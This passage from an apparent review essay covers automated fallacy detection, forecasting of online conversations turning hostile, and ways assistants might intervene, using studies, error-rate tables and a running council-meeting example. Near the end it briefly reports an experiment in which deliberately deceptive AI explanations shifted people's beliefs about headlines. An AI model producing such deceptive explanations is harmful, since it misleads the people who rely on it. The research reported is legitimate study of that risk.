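1. They took a fallacious comment, such as a bad appeal to authority.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new, valid argument on the same topic, with the same scheme, that answered the critical question the original failed. This is the matched argument. It did not reuse the original's wording, so leftover phrases could not trigger a flag.
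3. Gemini also wrote a control, meant to be equally valid and similar in topic, length and style, but with a different scheme.
4. A different model, DeepSeek, checked the results. It rejected matched arguments that had drifted from the scheme, failed the critical question or changed the conclusion. For CoCoLoFa, 655 matched arguments and 738 controls remained.
5. Three people who had not seen any detector's verdicts judged a sample of the matched arguments, with eight real fallacies planted among them. They confirmed 53 of the 56 from CoCoLoFa as valid, and each caught at least six of the planted fallacies.

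The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6 per cent of the benchmark's own non-fallacious comments and 58.9 per cent of the matched arguments. Of the 53 arguments that people had confirmed as valid, it wrongly flagged 30 (56.6 per cent). The sample is small, but even the low end of the margin of error, 43 per cent, is far above the 16.6 per cent for the benchmark's comments.

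The controls help to explain why. The detector labelled 85.9 per cent of them with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they really used, and only 0.4 per cent with the fallacy in the original comment. If it had been reacting to the topic or to the polish of machine-written text, its labels would not have followed the scheme so closely. It had learned to recognise kinds of argument, but not to judge whether someone had used them well. (The controls were less reliably valid than the matched arguments. People confirmed 31 of the 40 they checked.)

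Singh and colleagues also tested three large language models not trained on the benchmark. The gap between the two rates was much smaller for these models, partly because they wrongly flagged more of the benchmark's own negatives than ModernBERT did.

| Detector | False alarms on the benchmark's own negatives | False alarms on matched valid arguments |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
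| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

These models had to name a type of fallacy or answer "none". When Singh and colleagues asked only whether each argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own negatives, by 33 percentage points for Haiku 4.5. One likely reason is that some of the comments the benchmark labels as not fallacious are still poor arguments, which a model can fault more freely when it doesn't have to pick from eight labels. The gap between 16.6 and 58.9 per cent was therefore found in a small trained classifier and doesn't hold for every detector. But when Sonnet 5 had to name a type, it wrongly flagged more than a third of the matched arguments, mostly as the fallacy that shares their scheme.

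Singh and colleagues warn that these figures don't predict a detector's error rate in use, which would depend on how often people make valid arguments of this kind. Natural examples were so rare that the researchers could confirm only 13, and ModernBERT flagged seven of them. The same detector flagged 26 per cent of the non-fallacious Reddit arguments in Touché 2026, a competition whose organisers chose those arguments because they resembled fallacies. Such arguments would probably be much more common in a public consultation than in a comment thread, because people in consultations cite surveys, experts and what happened in the next town.

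### The fallacy fork

A decade earlier, the philosophers Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) had described a similar problem, the "fallacy fork", in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*. If you define a fallacy strictly, so that it is always an error, you will find few real examples. If you loosen the definition to fit what people really say, it will also cover reasonable arguments. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, Boudry describes how students assigned to find fallacies accept weaker examples because clear ones are hard to find.

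Dataset builders have faced the same choice. The clearest examples come from quizzes, a joke forum and writers working to order. But even some comments written to order turn out to be sound, and linguists checking CoCoLoFa judged 12 of the 237 comments to be "fallacy-like" but valid. One of CoCoLoFa's definitions is also loose. It counts it as a fallacy to insist that a claim is true simply because a valid expert said so, without other evidence. Its example is citing Richard Dawkins on evolution, but someone who isn't a biologist has good reason to take Dawkins's word for that.

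MAFALDA's definition is even broader. It counts any argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, which, taken literally, would include "The forecast says rain, so take an umbrella." In an example from LOGIC, a doctor keeps using a drug for pancreatitis because the department has used it for years and has been satisfied with the results. LOGIC labels this "irrelevant authority", but the department's experience is still evidence, though much weaker than a clinical trial.

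Critics dispute the claim that clear-cut fallacies are rare. Boudry (2018), in *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"*, reports that the sceptic Steven Novella recommended spending "some time in the trenches" with active sceptics, and that other readers said they had abundant evidence of fallacies. The datasets can't settle this, because researchers chose most of the texts hoping to find fallacies. The other half of the dilemma has stronger support, since the matched arguments show that a definition based on form will catch good reasoning along with bad. For this reason, Gascon argues for abandoning the concept of fallacy.

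### Measuring an argument's strength

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford replace the verdict of fallacy with a degree of strength. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, show that arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. The fault in a bad example must therefore lie in its content. Their account, which they developed further in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For an appeal to authority, the rule is

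odds after hearing the source = odds before × P(source says so | claim true) / P(source says so | claim false).

Suppose the councillor had supported the claim that the closure won't hurt the shops by citing someone who agrees. The table gives invented figures for three such people. It shows how likely each would be to endorse the closure if it were harmless and if it were harmful, and what a listener should believe after hearing the endorsement.

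| Source | Endorses it if harmless | Endorses it if harmful | Listener who began at 50% | Listener who began at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Economist who has studied street closures | 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| Television chef | 60% | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| Consultant paid to support the plan | 95% | 95% | 50% | 10% |

The economist is four times as likely to endorse a harmless closure as a harmful one (80 divided by 20). For a listener who began 50 per cent confident in the claim, the endorsement raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. For a sceptic who began at 10 per cent, it raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the same argument, even though one now believes the claim and the other still doubts it.

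The consultant's endorsement should change nobody's mind, because the consultant would have given it either way. This holds even if the consultant is the best qualified of the three, so a detector that checked only credentials would overrate this argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments neglect the source's reliability, which the Bayesian approach can take into account. By contrast, if the councillor offered nothing but the appeal to the economist, a detector that applied CoCoLoFa's definition would flag it, even though it is the strongest of the three appeals.

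The same reasoning applies to turn 7. "Nobody has shown me that they will suffer" is weak evidence that the shops are safe if nobody has looked. If the council had tried the closure for a month, checked every shop's takings and found no losses, that would be good evidence.

Nobody knows how often this economist is wrong about streets like Alder Street, so software would have no reliable source for the numbers. If it made up a figure, it would be presenting a guess as a measurement. Without a figure, it could still usefully ask whether the economist would have said the same thing if the claim were false.

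Pragma-dialecticians raise a different objection, that persuasive force and reasonable conduct are separate matters. Oaksford and Hahn explain in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* that pragma-dialecticians judge whether a personal attack is reasonable by the stage of the discussion at which it occurs, while their experiment measures how convincing people find it. An informative attack can still break the rules of discussion. If the councillor had made false promises about three earlier schemes, that record would lower the probability of the claim about the shops, and the resident could fairly mention it. But using it to stop the councillor from speaking would break Rule 1. Likewise, a councillor whose claim is 80 per cent likely to be true still breaks Rule 2 by refusing to defend it.

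Boudry and colleagues think that pragma-dialectics faces its own version of the fork. They have a point, since applying a rule such as relevance to real talk takes a lot of interpretation, and a generous enough reading will excuse almost anything. But the Bayesian account can't replace these rules about speakers' obligations to one another, because it only covers how far listeners should believe a claim. A detector of evasion needs the rules, because the councillor's failure in turn 7 would be the same whether or not the shops turned out to be fine.

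### Misrepresenting an opponent

A detector can find some fallacies only by comparing two turns. Suppose the councillor had answered turn 4 with "So you'd leave children dodging traffic until somebody has filled in a spreadsheet." This would be a straw man, which breaks Rule 3, because the resident asked whether a count existed and never said that safety should wait for one. To catch it, a detector would have to identify the view the councillor attributes to the resident, find what the resident actually said (including anything since withdrawn), and decide whether the difference matters. If the resident had said earlier that no street should change without a full count, the reply would be a harsh but fair account of what that position implies.

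An example from Papadopulos and colleagues shows how models lose track of the comparison between a proposal and an exaggerated version of it. A teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who completed a hard assignment. The professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students will stop working. LOGIC labels this an "extension fallacy", which means attacking an exaggerated version of a view. When asked to summarise the logic of the exchange and then classify it, four models gave four different labels. Only o4-mini was right, and its summary included the fact that the professor had exaggerated the proposal. Llama 3.3 kept only the professor's prediction and labelled the exchange a false cause. Gemma 3 treated the two proposals as one and labelled it a deductive error. GPT-4.1 mini recorded both proposals but labelled it a slippery slope, which LOGIC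 groups with hasty generalisation.

This is a single illustration, and better evidence is scarce. The test with matched arguments doesn't cover the straw man, because it isn't one of CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types. Xu and colleagues found that their nine models recognised quotation out of context only 8 per cent of the time on average, the worst result for any type. However, their examples are not much like misquoting an opponent, because they are jokes that take a saying literally, such as asking whether an apple a day will prevent someone from getting a PhD.

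Results from a related task suggest that stronger models still have trouble connecting an argument to the right claim. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an argument supported or opposed a given position. GPT-5.2 was right 92 per cent of the time on one collection and 78 per cent on another, where it also had to recognise sentences that were not arguments. A straw man detector would need to recognise implicit criticism and match arguments to specific claims, and the models made recurring errors in both.

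### Asking critical questions instead

An assistant could also ask the questions that would decide whether an argument is fallacious, instead of giving a verdict. If the councillor cites a professor who says the shops will be fine, the assistant could ask whether the professor studies retail, whether the remark was about streets like this one, and whether other experts agree. These questions are adapted from Walton's critical questions for expert opinion.

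This approach makes good use of what detectors have learned, because a model that recognises a scheme can select suitable questions even if it can't tell whether the speaker has used the scheme well. Mistakes also do less damage, since a speaker with a good argument only has to answer an unnecessary question rather than a false accusation. The method in *Follow My Lead* (2025), which lies between questions and labels, breaks the definition of each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no checks. This substantially improved classification by models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the tool displayed those checks, the speaker could see which one had failed and dispute it.

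*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed writing such questions as a task for language models and found that the models of the time produced many that were irrelevant or not critical. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) introduced about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and used them to test 11 models. In a competition the same year, systems had to write three useful questions about each of 34 contributions to debates.

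Scoring the questions is difficult because there is no complete list of good ones. According to the winning entry, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the organisers compared each new question with reference questions that people had already labelled. If the closest reference had a similarity of at least 0.6, the new question took its label; otherwise, a person judged it. This saves work, but similarly worded questions can differ in value. For example, "Has the professor studied shops?" and "Has the professor visited the shops?" are worded almost identically, but only the answer to the first would help much in assessing the professor's expertise.

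Questions also take time to answer, and people can use them to obstruct. Every scheme has several critical questions, and each answer is a new claim that can be questioned in turn. An assistant that asked all of them would behave like Ronda, who objected to the dishwasher until the proposal collapsed. The assistant would need to choose the one or two whose answers could change somebody's mind, which again requires judging where the argument is weak. The questions may be most useful to people who are learning to examine arguments, as in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), which uses Socratic questioning. For turn 7, the most useful question is "What are you basing that on?", which the resident has already asked.

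## Forecasting that a discussion will turn hostile

Software that detects abuse checks comments that people have already posted. In the Alder Street exchange it would find nothing before turn 8, when the resident attacks the councillor's motives. Forecasting software has to act earlier, so that a warning can reach the speakers (as ConvoWizard's does) or a moderator while the discussion is still civil. After every turn it must either raise an alarm that the discussion is heading towards an attack or wait for the next turn. The attack may come in the very next comment, ten comments later or never. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) call this difficulty an "unknown horizon" in *Trouble on the Horizon*. An alarm at turn 4 would leave the speakers time to calm down, but it might be unnecessary, because the councillor could still produce the customer count in turn 5 and end the quarrel. Waiting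 until turn 7 would give the software stronger evidence, but the attack comes in the next comment.

### The conversations behind the forecasts

Most research on hostile breakdown uses a pair of datasets called Conversations Gone Awry, after the 2018 paper that introduced the task. The smaller one has 4,188 conversations from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. To collect the first 1,270, *Conversations Gone Awry* used an automatic toxicity score to find conversations that seemed to start politely and end badly. Three people then read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14 per cent in which all three saw a personal attack at the end. A further check removed conversations that were already rude before the attack.

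The larger dataset, in the version Kim and colleagues use, has 20,576 threads from ChangeMyView. Its labels come from moderators' deletions, and nobody checked that the earlier comments were civil. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran an automatic classifier over an older version and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9 per cent of the threads, compared with 0.1 per cent of the Wikipedia conversations. A good score on the ChangeMyView threads may therefore come partly from recognising hostility that has already begun.

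The first forecasts, in 2018, used only the opening comment and the first reply. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in openings that later led to an attack, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in conversations that stayed calm. Given two conversations, one of which would break down, a program using such features identified that one 61.6 per cent of the time. People did so 72 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs.

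Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, the first model that made a new forecast after every comment. It learned to write plausible next comments from a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, and then learned from the labelled ones to estimate the risk of an attack. On Wikipedia, its first warning came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half of the warnings came at least three hours ahead. But it also gave warnings in 44 per cent of the calm Wikipedia conversations and 51 per cent of the calm Reddit threads.

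Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard switched to BERT, a language model trained on general text, and tried training it on unfinished conversations as well as complete ones. On Wikipedia, BERT then gave earlier warnings but was slightly less accurate. On the Reddit threads, BERT trained this way had a lower F1 score than CRAFT. The researchers suspect that this training multiplied the errors in the data, because each badly labelled thread became several training examples.

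### What the 2025 benchmark found

Researchers had tested these models under different conditions, so the scores were hard to compare. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* tested 13 models under the same conditions. As usual, each model raised the alarm as soon as pₖ, its estimate of the risk after k comments, passed a threshold T. The paper used the T that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of threads. The table shows four of the models on the Reddit threads. Half of these threads end in an attack, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

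| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Average warning (comments) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT (base version) | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa (large version) | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

Only the large language models were more than 70 per cent accurate. Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, was the most accurate, but it wrongly predicted hostility in a third of the threads that stayed calm. A stronger model from 2026 would probably do better. Its accuracy would still be limited, because how a thread develops also depends on things that no transcript contains, such as who reads it next.

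In one experiment, hiding everything except the latest comment lowered Gemma 2's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that most of its skill comes from judging how heated the latest comment is, and little comes from following how the argument developed. The earlier comments mattered more for correcting mistakes. With the full thread, Gemma 2 withdrew more of its wrong alarms than its right ones by the end of the conversation. With only the latest comment, it withdrew more of its right alarms than its wrong ones.

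The way researchers train these models also contributes to the false alarms. Each thread has a single label, which records how it ended, and the model learns from the thread without its last comment. If two people nearly turned hostile and then made up, the training example includes their reconciliation. In use, the model has to score the tense moment before anyone has made up, and it tends to overestimate the risk. This would explain why the best thresholds for the six leading models averaged 0.65 rather than 0.5. Without a tuned threshold, Gemma 2's accuracy dropped to 67.4 per cent.

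### How people decide when to wait

Until 2026, nobody had measured how well people do at the same task. Kim and colleagues turned it into a game for nine volunteers. Each volunteer saw a Reddit thread one comment at a time and chose to reveal the next comment or guess that the thread would go awry. After each thread, they learned whether they were right. After a short warm-up, everyone played two rounds of ten threads. Both rounds used the same 84 threads, assigned to different people.

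The volunteers improved with practice. In the second round they were right 70 per cent of the time, about as often as Gemma 2, but they made far fewer false alarms. Their false-positive rate fell from 24.4 per cent in the first round to 15.6 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent for the model on the same threads. Fewer false alarms came with lower recall, as the volunteers caught only 55.6 per cent of the threads that ended in an attack.

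The 15.6 per cent rate is based on only seven false alarms in 45 judgements of calm threads, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 29 per cent. Even the top of that range is below the model's rate.

The volunteers differed from Gemma 2 in which tense moments they flagged, not in needing a higher risk before they raised the alarm. On average, Gemma 2's estimate of the risk was 0.61 when the volunteers raised the alarm and 0.72 when the model did. The next comment lowered that estimate after 61 per cent of the model's alarms but only 24 per cent of the volunteers', which suggests that people could often sense when a tense moment was about to pass.

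### Simulating the next reply

Kim and colleagues tried to give the software a similar sense of when to wait. Their method adds a step between the estimate and the alarm:

1. After each comment, Gemma 2 estimates the risk of an attack. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the system waits as usual.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, a second language model (a version of Llama 3.1 trained on ChangeMyView threads) writes ten possible next replies.
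3. Gemma 2 estimates the risk again for each of the ten imagined continuations. A continuation counts as calm if the new estimate is not above the threshold.
4. If more than seven of the ten are calm, the system holds the alarm and waits for the next real comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.
5. When the next real comment arrives, the process starts again.

With cₖ for the number of calm continuations after comment k, the rule becomes:

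raise the alarm at the first k for which pₖ > T and cₖ ≤ 7.

In one thread about whether people "police" the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, a participant asked another, "So what is your opinion?", and offered an unflattering guess at the answer. Gemma 2 estimated the risk of hostility at 0.65, high enough for an alarm, but the system did not raise one because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The participant who asked the question later explained that the other person's position was unclear and that the question was fair, and the thread stayed civil.

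The method fails when the simulated replies are calmer than the real one. In a thread about whether humans can understand God, one person told another to address what a third had said "with counterpoints". Again nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, and the system waited. The real reply ended with a sarcastic "There, that better?", which none of the simulations had predicted. The estimated risk never went back above the threshold, and a moderator soon deleted a comment for hostility.

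The table gives the results for the whole Reddit test set, averaged over five training runs.

| System | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 alone | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2, holding alarms after simulation | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2, holding alarms at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

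The system made fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. These changes were about the same size, and half of the test threads contain an attack, so accuracy didn't change. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm.

The last row shows that a higher threshold would have removed just as many false alarms. Kim and colleagues chose that threshold using the test answers, which no real system could do, and the simulations still had slightly higher recall, by 1.6 percentage points. The evidence that the system waits at the right moments is stronger. The estimated risk fell after 83.5 per cent of the alarms it held back, compared with 55.3 per cent of all the moments when Gemma 2 alone would have raised one.

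The method barely helped on Wikipedia. It cut the false-positive rate from 36.7 to 35.3 per cent but lowered recall by nearly four points. A well-chosen threshold did better. Kim and colleagues point out that the Wikipedia dataset contains few recoveries because the people who built it removed conversations that were rude before the end. The simulations also extend only one reply ahead, so the method can't predict a reconciliation that takes several turns.

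### Why most alarms would be false

Half the threads in the test set turn hostile. Suppose instead that only 50 of a forum's 1,000 threads do. The improved system would catch 68.4 per cent of those 50, or about 34. It would also raise false alarms on 26.7 per cent of the 950 calm threads, or about 254. Only 34 of its 288 alarms, or 12 per cent, would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

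| Forecaster | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 alone | 38 | 326 | 10% |
| Holding the alarm if more than seven replies are calm | 34 | 254 | 12% |
| Holding the alarm if more than one reply is calm | 26 | 160 | 14% |
| Volunteers in their second round | 28 | 148 | 16% |

With the simulations, the forum would get 72 fewer false alarms but miss four more hostile threads, which many moderators might accept. But even among the volunteers' alarms, five out of six would be false. At the improved system's recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 3.6 per cent for half of the alarms to be right.

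The figure of 50 is an assumption. *Conversations Gone Awry* cites an estimate that about 1 per cent of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. The share of conversations with an attack could be higher, because a conversation has several comments. If only 10 threads in 1,000 turned hostile, fewer than 3 per cent of the improved system's alarms would be correct.

The error rates might also differ in a real forum. Each calm thread in the test set comes from the same post as a hostile one, so it is probably more contentious than the average calm thread and more likely to set off an alarm. A forum with milder discussions could have a lower false-positive rate. Longer threads could raise it, because a single alarm at any point makes a calm thread a false positive, and every new comment is another chance for one. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warned in 2019 that a stricter threshold would be appropriate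 where attacks are rare, and that nobody had established whether the loss of recall would be acceptable.

### GitHub and other communities

The best published scores are for GitHub discussions. Imran and colleagues first prompt a language model to summarise how the participants are treating each other, including their intentions, rhetoric, changes in tone and what set off the tension, but leaving out the code and technical claims. They then give the model only this summary and prompt it to estimate the probability that the thread will turn toxic. With Qwen 2.5, this method had 94.5 per cent precision and 86.2 per cent recall on 159 toxic and 207 non-toxic threads, for an F1 score of 0.90. The F1 score was 0.80 on 308 threads that other researchers had collected.

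The GitHub test was easier than the Reddit one, so the result doesn't show that the problem has been solved on GitHub. The system made one forecast per toxic thread, using all the comments before the first toxic one, so it never had to choose between raising an alarm and waiting. Imran and colleagues also left out the 34 threads in which toxicity came without warning. If they had included those threads and the system had missed them all, its recall would have been 71 per cent.

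Even in this easier test, the system sometimes misread frank but friendly talk. In a thread about the rules of a game, the summary described the participants as becoming "confrontational" when they were only exchanging views. The system also missed sarcasm and quiet frustration.

A forecaster trained in one community may be of little use in another. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* trained several models on each of three communities and tested them on all three. The table shows the best macro-F1 for each pair of training and test communities, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Guessing would score 0.50.

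| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on ChangeMyView | Tested on GitHub |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GitHub | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The models trained on GitHub did worse than guessing on ChangeMyView. Much of the problem seems to be the threshold. When half the test threads turn hostile, a system that makes the same prediction for every thread scores 0.33, so a score of 0.36 suggests that nearly all the estimates fell on one side of the threshold set for GitHub. The best of these models still ranked the ChangeMyView threads somewhat better than chance, and a new threshold would make use of part of that ability. But setting one requires labelled threads from the new community, which small forums often lack.

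The study's remedy is to teach the forecaster to also recognise the actions that comments perform, such as complaining, criticising or suggesting. A large language model labels each sentence in the training threads with one or more of 50 such actions, and the forecaster learns to predict these labels alongside the risk of hostility. Programmers and debaters use very different vocabulary, but both complain and criticise. The labels helped most when the new community was very different from the one used for training. For models trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub, they raised the best macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.65.

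### Courteous evasion and heated argument

All of these systems forecast rudeness, so they would miss a polite derailment. In the Alder Street exchange, the councillor's reply in turn 3 opens with thanks, one of the features that *Conversations Gone Awry* found in conversations that stay calm. If the resident had given up at that point, the exchange would have counted as a success in any of these datasets, even though nobody had answered the question about the customers. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard noted in 2021 that types of derailment other than personal attacks remained unexplored.

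A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and flag people who argue well but bluntly. Turn 4 contains a direct question and a complaint about the previous answer, and turn 6 has a question for the councillor, "What are you basing that on?" Both resemble the openings that precede attacks. Imran and colleagues found that GitHub comments at the point of derailment contained more "why" and "how" questions than ordinary comments, and more words such as "because" and "since". A critical discussion consists of asking for reasons and giving them, so a forecaster that learns these signs will sometimes raise an alarm about an argument that is going as it should.

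In a three-line example from Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, one person asks, "Where's your source?" The other says they are still looking for it, and the first obscenely accuses them of making it all up. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard would like a forecaster to warn after the first line. But that line is a fair request for evidence, and in most conversations the other person answers it with a source.

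Evasion can also contribute to hostility. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil open their paper with two Wikipedia editors arguing about when a Belgian political crisis began. One asks which reliable sources date it from 2007 and gets a sarcastic reply. The same editor asks again for a source, and the other responds by demanding to know how the two crises differ. None of these comments is offensive on its own, but the conversation later ends in a personal attack. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil attribute the growing tension to "dismissive answers to repeated questioning", and a forecaster may well pick up that pattern.

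However, the forecast is a single probability for the whole conversation, so it doesn't identify the missing source or the person who failed to supply it. In the Alder Street discussion, the risk would probably jump at turn 4, when the resident loses patience, although the cause is the councillor's non-answer in turn 3. Someone who saw only that jump could easily blame the resident.

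## What an assistant does when it detects a violation

Suppose a detector flags turn 3 of the Alder Street exchange, in which the councillor thanks the resident but doesn't say whether anyone counted the customers. The assistant could warn the councillor before the reply goes out, suggest better wording, mark the reply for readers, alert a moderator, or put the unanswered question to the whole meeting. Mistakes do more harm in public, because a wrong mark can damage someone's reputation, whereas a wrong private warning wastes a few seconds of one person's time. Researchers have tested some of these options much more thoroughly than others, mostly on rudeness or faulty logic rather than evasion.

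### A private warning on a draft

ConvoWizard, a browser extension for the debating forum ChangeMyView, starts when a user clicks "reply". If it estimates the risk of hostility in the thread at more than 0.55, it shows a warning on a red background. It then rescores the draft every five seconds and tells the user whether the reply might raise or lower the tension. Chang and colleagues worded the messages to avoid blaming anyone or telling the user what to do.

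Chang and colleagues tested the tool in two phases. In the first, users had the full tool for 30 days, and 47 of them completed a survey at the end. In the second, which lasted 60 days and which 14 people finished, the tool switched on or off at random for each post whose discussion a person joined. This let the researchers compare the same person's drafts with and without the tool, using 334 matched pairs. The table shows the results for threads the software rated risky.

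| | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average drafting time | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Comments classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

People spent 9 per cent longer on their drafts when the tool was on. In calm threads they spent 7 per cent longer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having the tool on the screen rather than from its warning about the thread.

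The estimated risk of a draft also tended to fall slightly as people wrote with the tool and to rise as they wrote without it. However, the same model produced both the warnings and these estimates, so the fall shows that users wrote drafts the model rated as less risky, which may not mean that other people found the replies calmer. One participant reported rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange".

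In the survey, 77 per cent of participants called ConvoWizard's feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54 per cent said it had kept them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62 per cent said false positives were a common issue, while 34 per cent said the same of missed tension. This is unsurprising, because the tool runs on CRAFT, the early forecaster that raised alarms in about half of the calm Reddit threads. One participant stopped paying much attention to the feedback because it changed so often, and suspected they had ignored some that would have helped. So besides wasting a few seconds, false alarms can lead people to ignore correct ones.

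The participants had volunteered for a study of civility, so other users might be less receptive. Chang and colleagues also did not measure whether the threads stayed civil after the revised replies.

A warning about turn 3 could be more specific than a risk score: "The resident asked whether the council has counted the customers. You haven't answered this in your draft." The councillor could check this in seconds and dismiss it if it was wrong. ConvoWizard's results suggest that some people would pause and revise their drafts, but they don't show that people would supply the missing answer.

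### A suggested rewording

An assistant can go further and write the alternative itself. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 people in online chats about American gun laws. The study paired people who disagreed and, in some pairs, gave one person an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old. Before a message went out, the assistant offered three versions of it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

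The partners benefited most. After at least one intervention, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in chats without the assistant did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher if the chat reached the full four interventions, as it did for only 44 per cent of participants. The writers did not report clearly better conversations, but their respect for opponents rose by nearly as much as their partners'. The assistant changed views on gun laws no more than an ordinary chat did. When Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again almost three months later, they found no lasting effects.

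This assistant had no detector. It stepped in at every other turn on any message longer than four words. The experiment therefore shows how gentler wording affects a conversation, but not what happens when software singles out a message as bad.

A needless suggestion does little harm if the writer can reject it. A greater danger is that the rewording leaves out something important. Argyle and colleagues checked that rewording did not change the mix of topics, but a message can stay on topic and lose its question. Turn 4 could become "I can see that you care about the traders. Did anybody count the customers?", which is kinder and keeps the question. If the assistant kept only the first sentence, the message would be even kinder, but the councillor would have no question to answer.

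Rewording would do nothing for turn 3, which is already polite and appreciative. It lacks a fact that only the council can supply.

### A mark that readers can see

Readers need an assistant to mark bad arguments only if they miss them on their own. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, measured how well people identify fallacies without help. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from the LOGIC collection and had language models write 800 versions that were more emotional. For example, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist". For each argument, three people each chose one of five fallacies or "none".

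Their combined verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.56 on the original arguments and an average of 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. The share of arguments they recognised as fallacious fell much less, from about 91 to 86 per cent, so emotional language mainly made it harder to say what was wrong. People did better when they felt enjoyment than when they felt fear or sadness.

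These figures probably overstate how well ordinary readers would do, because the participants knew they were looking for fallacies. The study also included no sound arguments, so it can't show how often people would mistake a sound argument for a fallacious one. Part of the drop may come from the rewriting, since in an earlier check the models had preserved the faulty reasoning in only 89 per cent of cases.

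If people can often tell that something is wrong but not what, a mark with only the word "fallacy" would add little. The browser assistant described earlier displays the name of a technique, but a description of the gap could help readers more. For example, a mark beside turn 3 might read "Doesn't say whether the council counted the customers", with a link to the question.

A false alarm does the most harm here because it accuses the speaker in front of an audience, and the speaker may never see the accusation. Readers may also believe it. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines with the help of an AI system. Deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did.

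The explanations in that experiment were designed to deceive, and a detector's unintended mistakes may be less persuasive. Still, the result is a problem for public marks. The accused can't answer a charge without knowing the reason for it, but a plausible reason can also make a false charge more convincing. Showing readers the question and the reply side by side would reduce this problem, because they could judge for themselves whether the reply answers the question. The same applies to proposals such as Forethought's rhetoric highlighting.

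### An alert to a moderator

A moderator can look into a flag before anyone else sees it. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for about an hour each and let them try a prototype on live discussions. The prototype followed eight pages likely to attract conflict, including those about Donald Trump and global warming. Its main screen ranked discussions by risk of turning hostile, with an arrow showing whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the risk. Clicking on a discussion opened the full text with a score beside each comment.

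The administrators needed such a list. One knew of 60 or more discussions always at risk and could only skip around among them. Five of the nine said the score and the arrow would help them find discussions to watch, and the scores mostly matched their own impressions. Some disagreed with the scores when they expected an angry editor to leave rather than attack anyone. The forecast does not cover that outcome, although losing editors is also a concern for Wikipedia.

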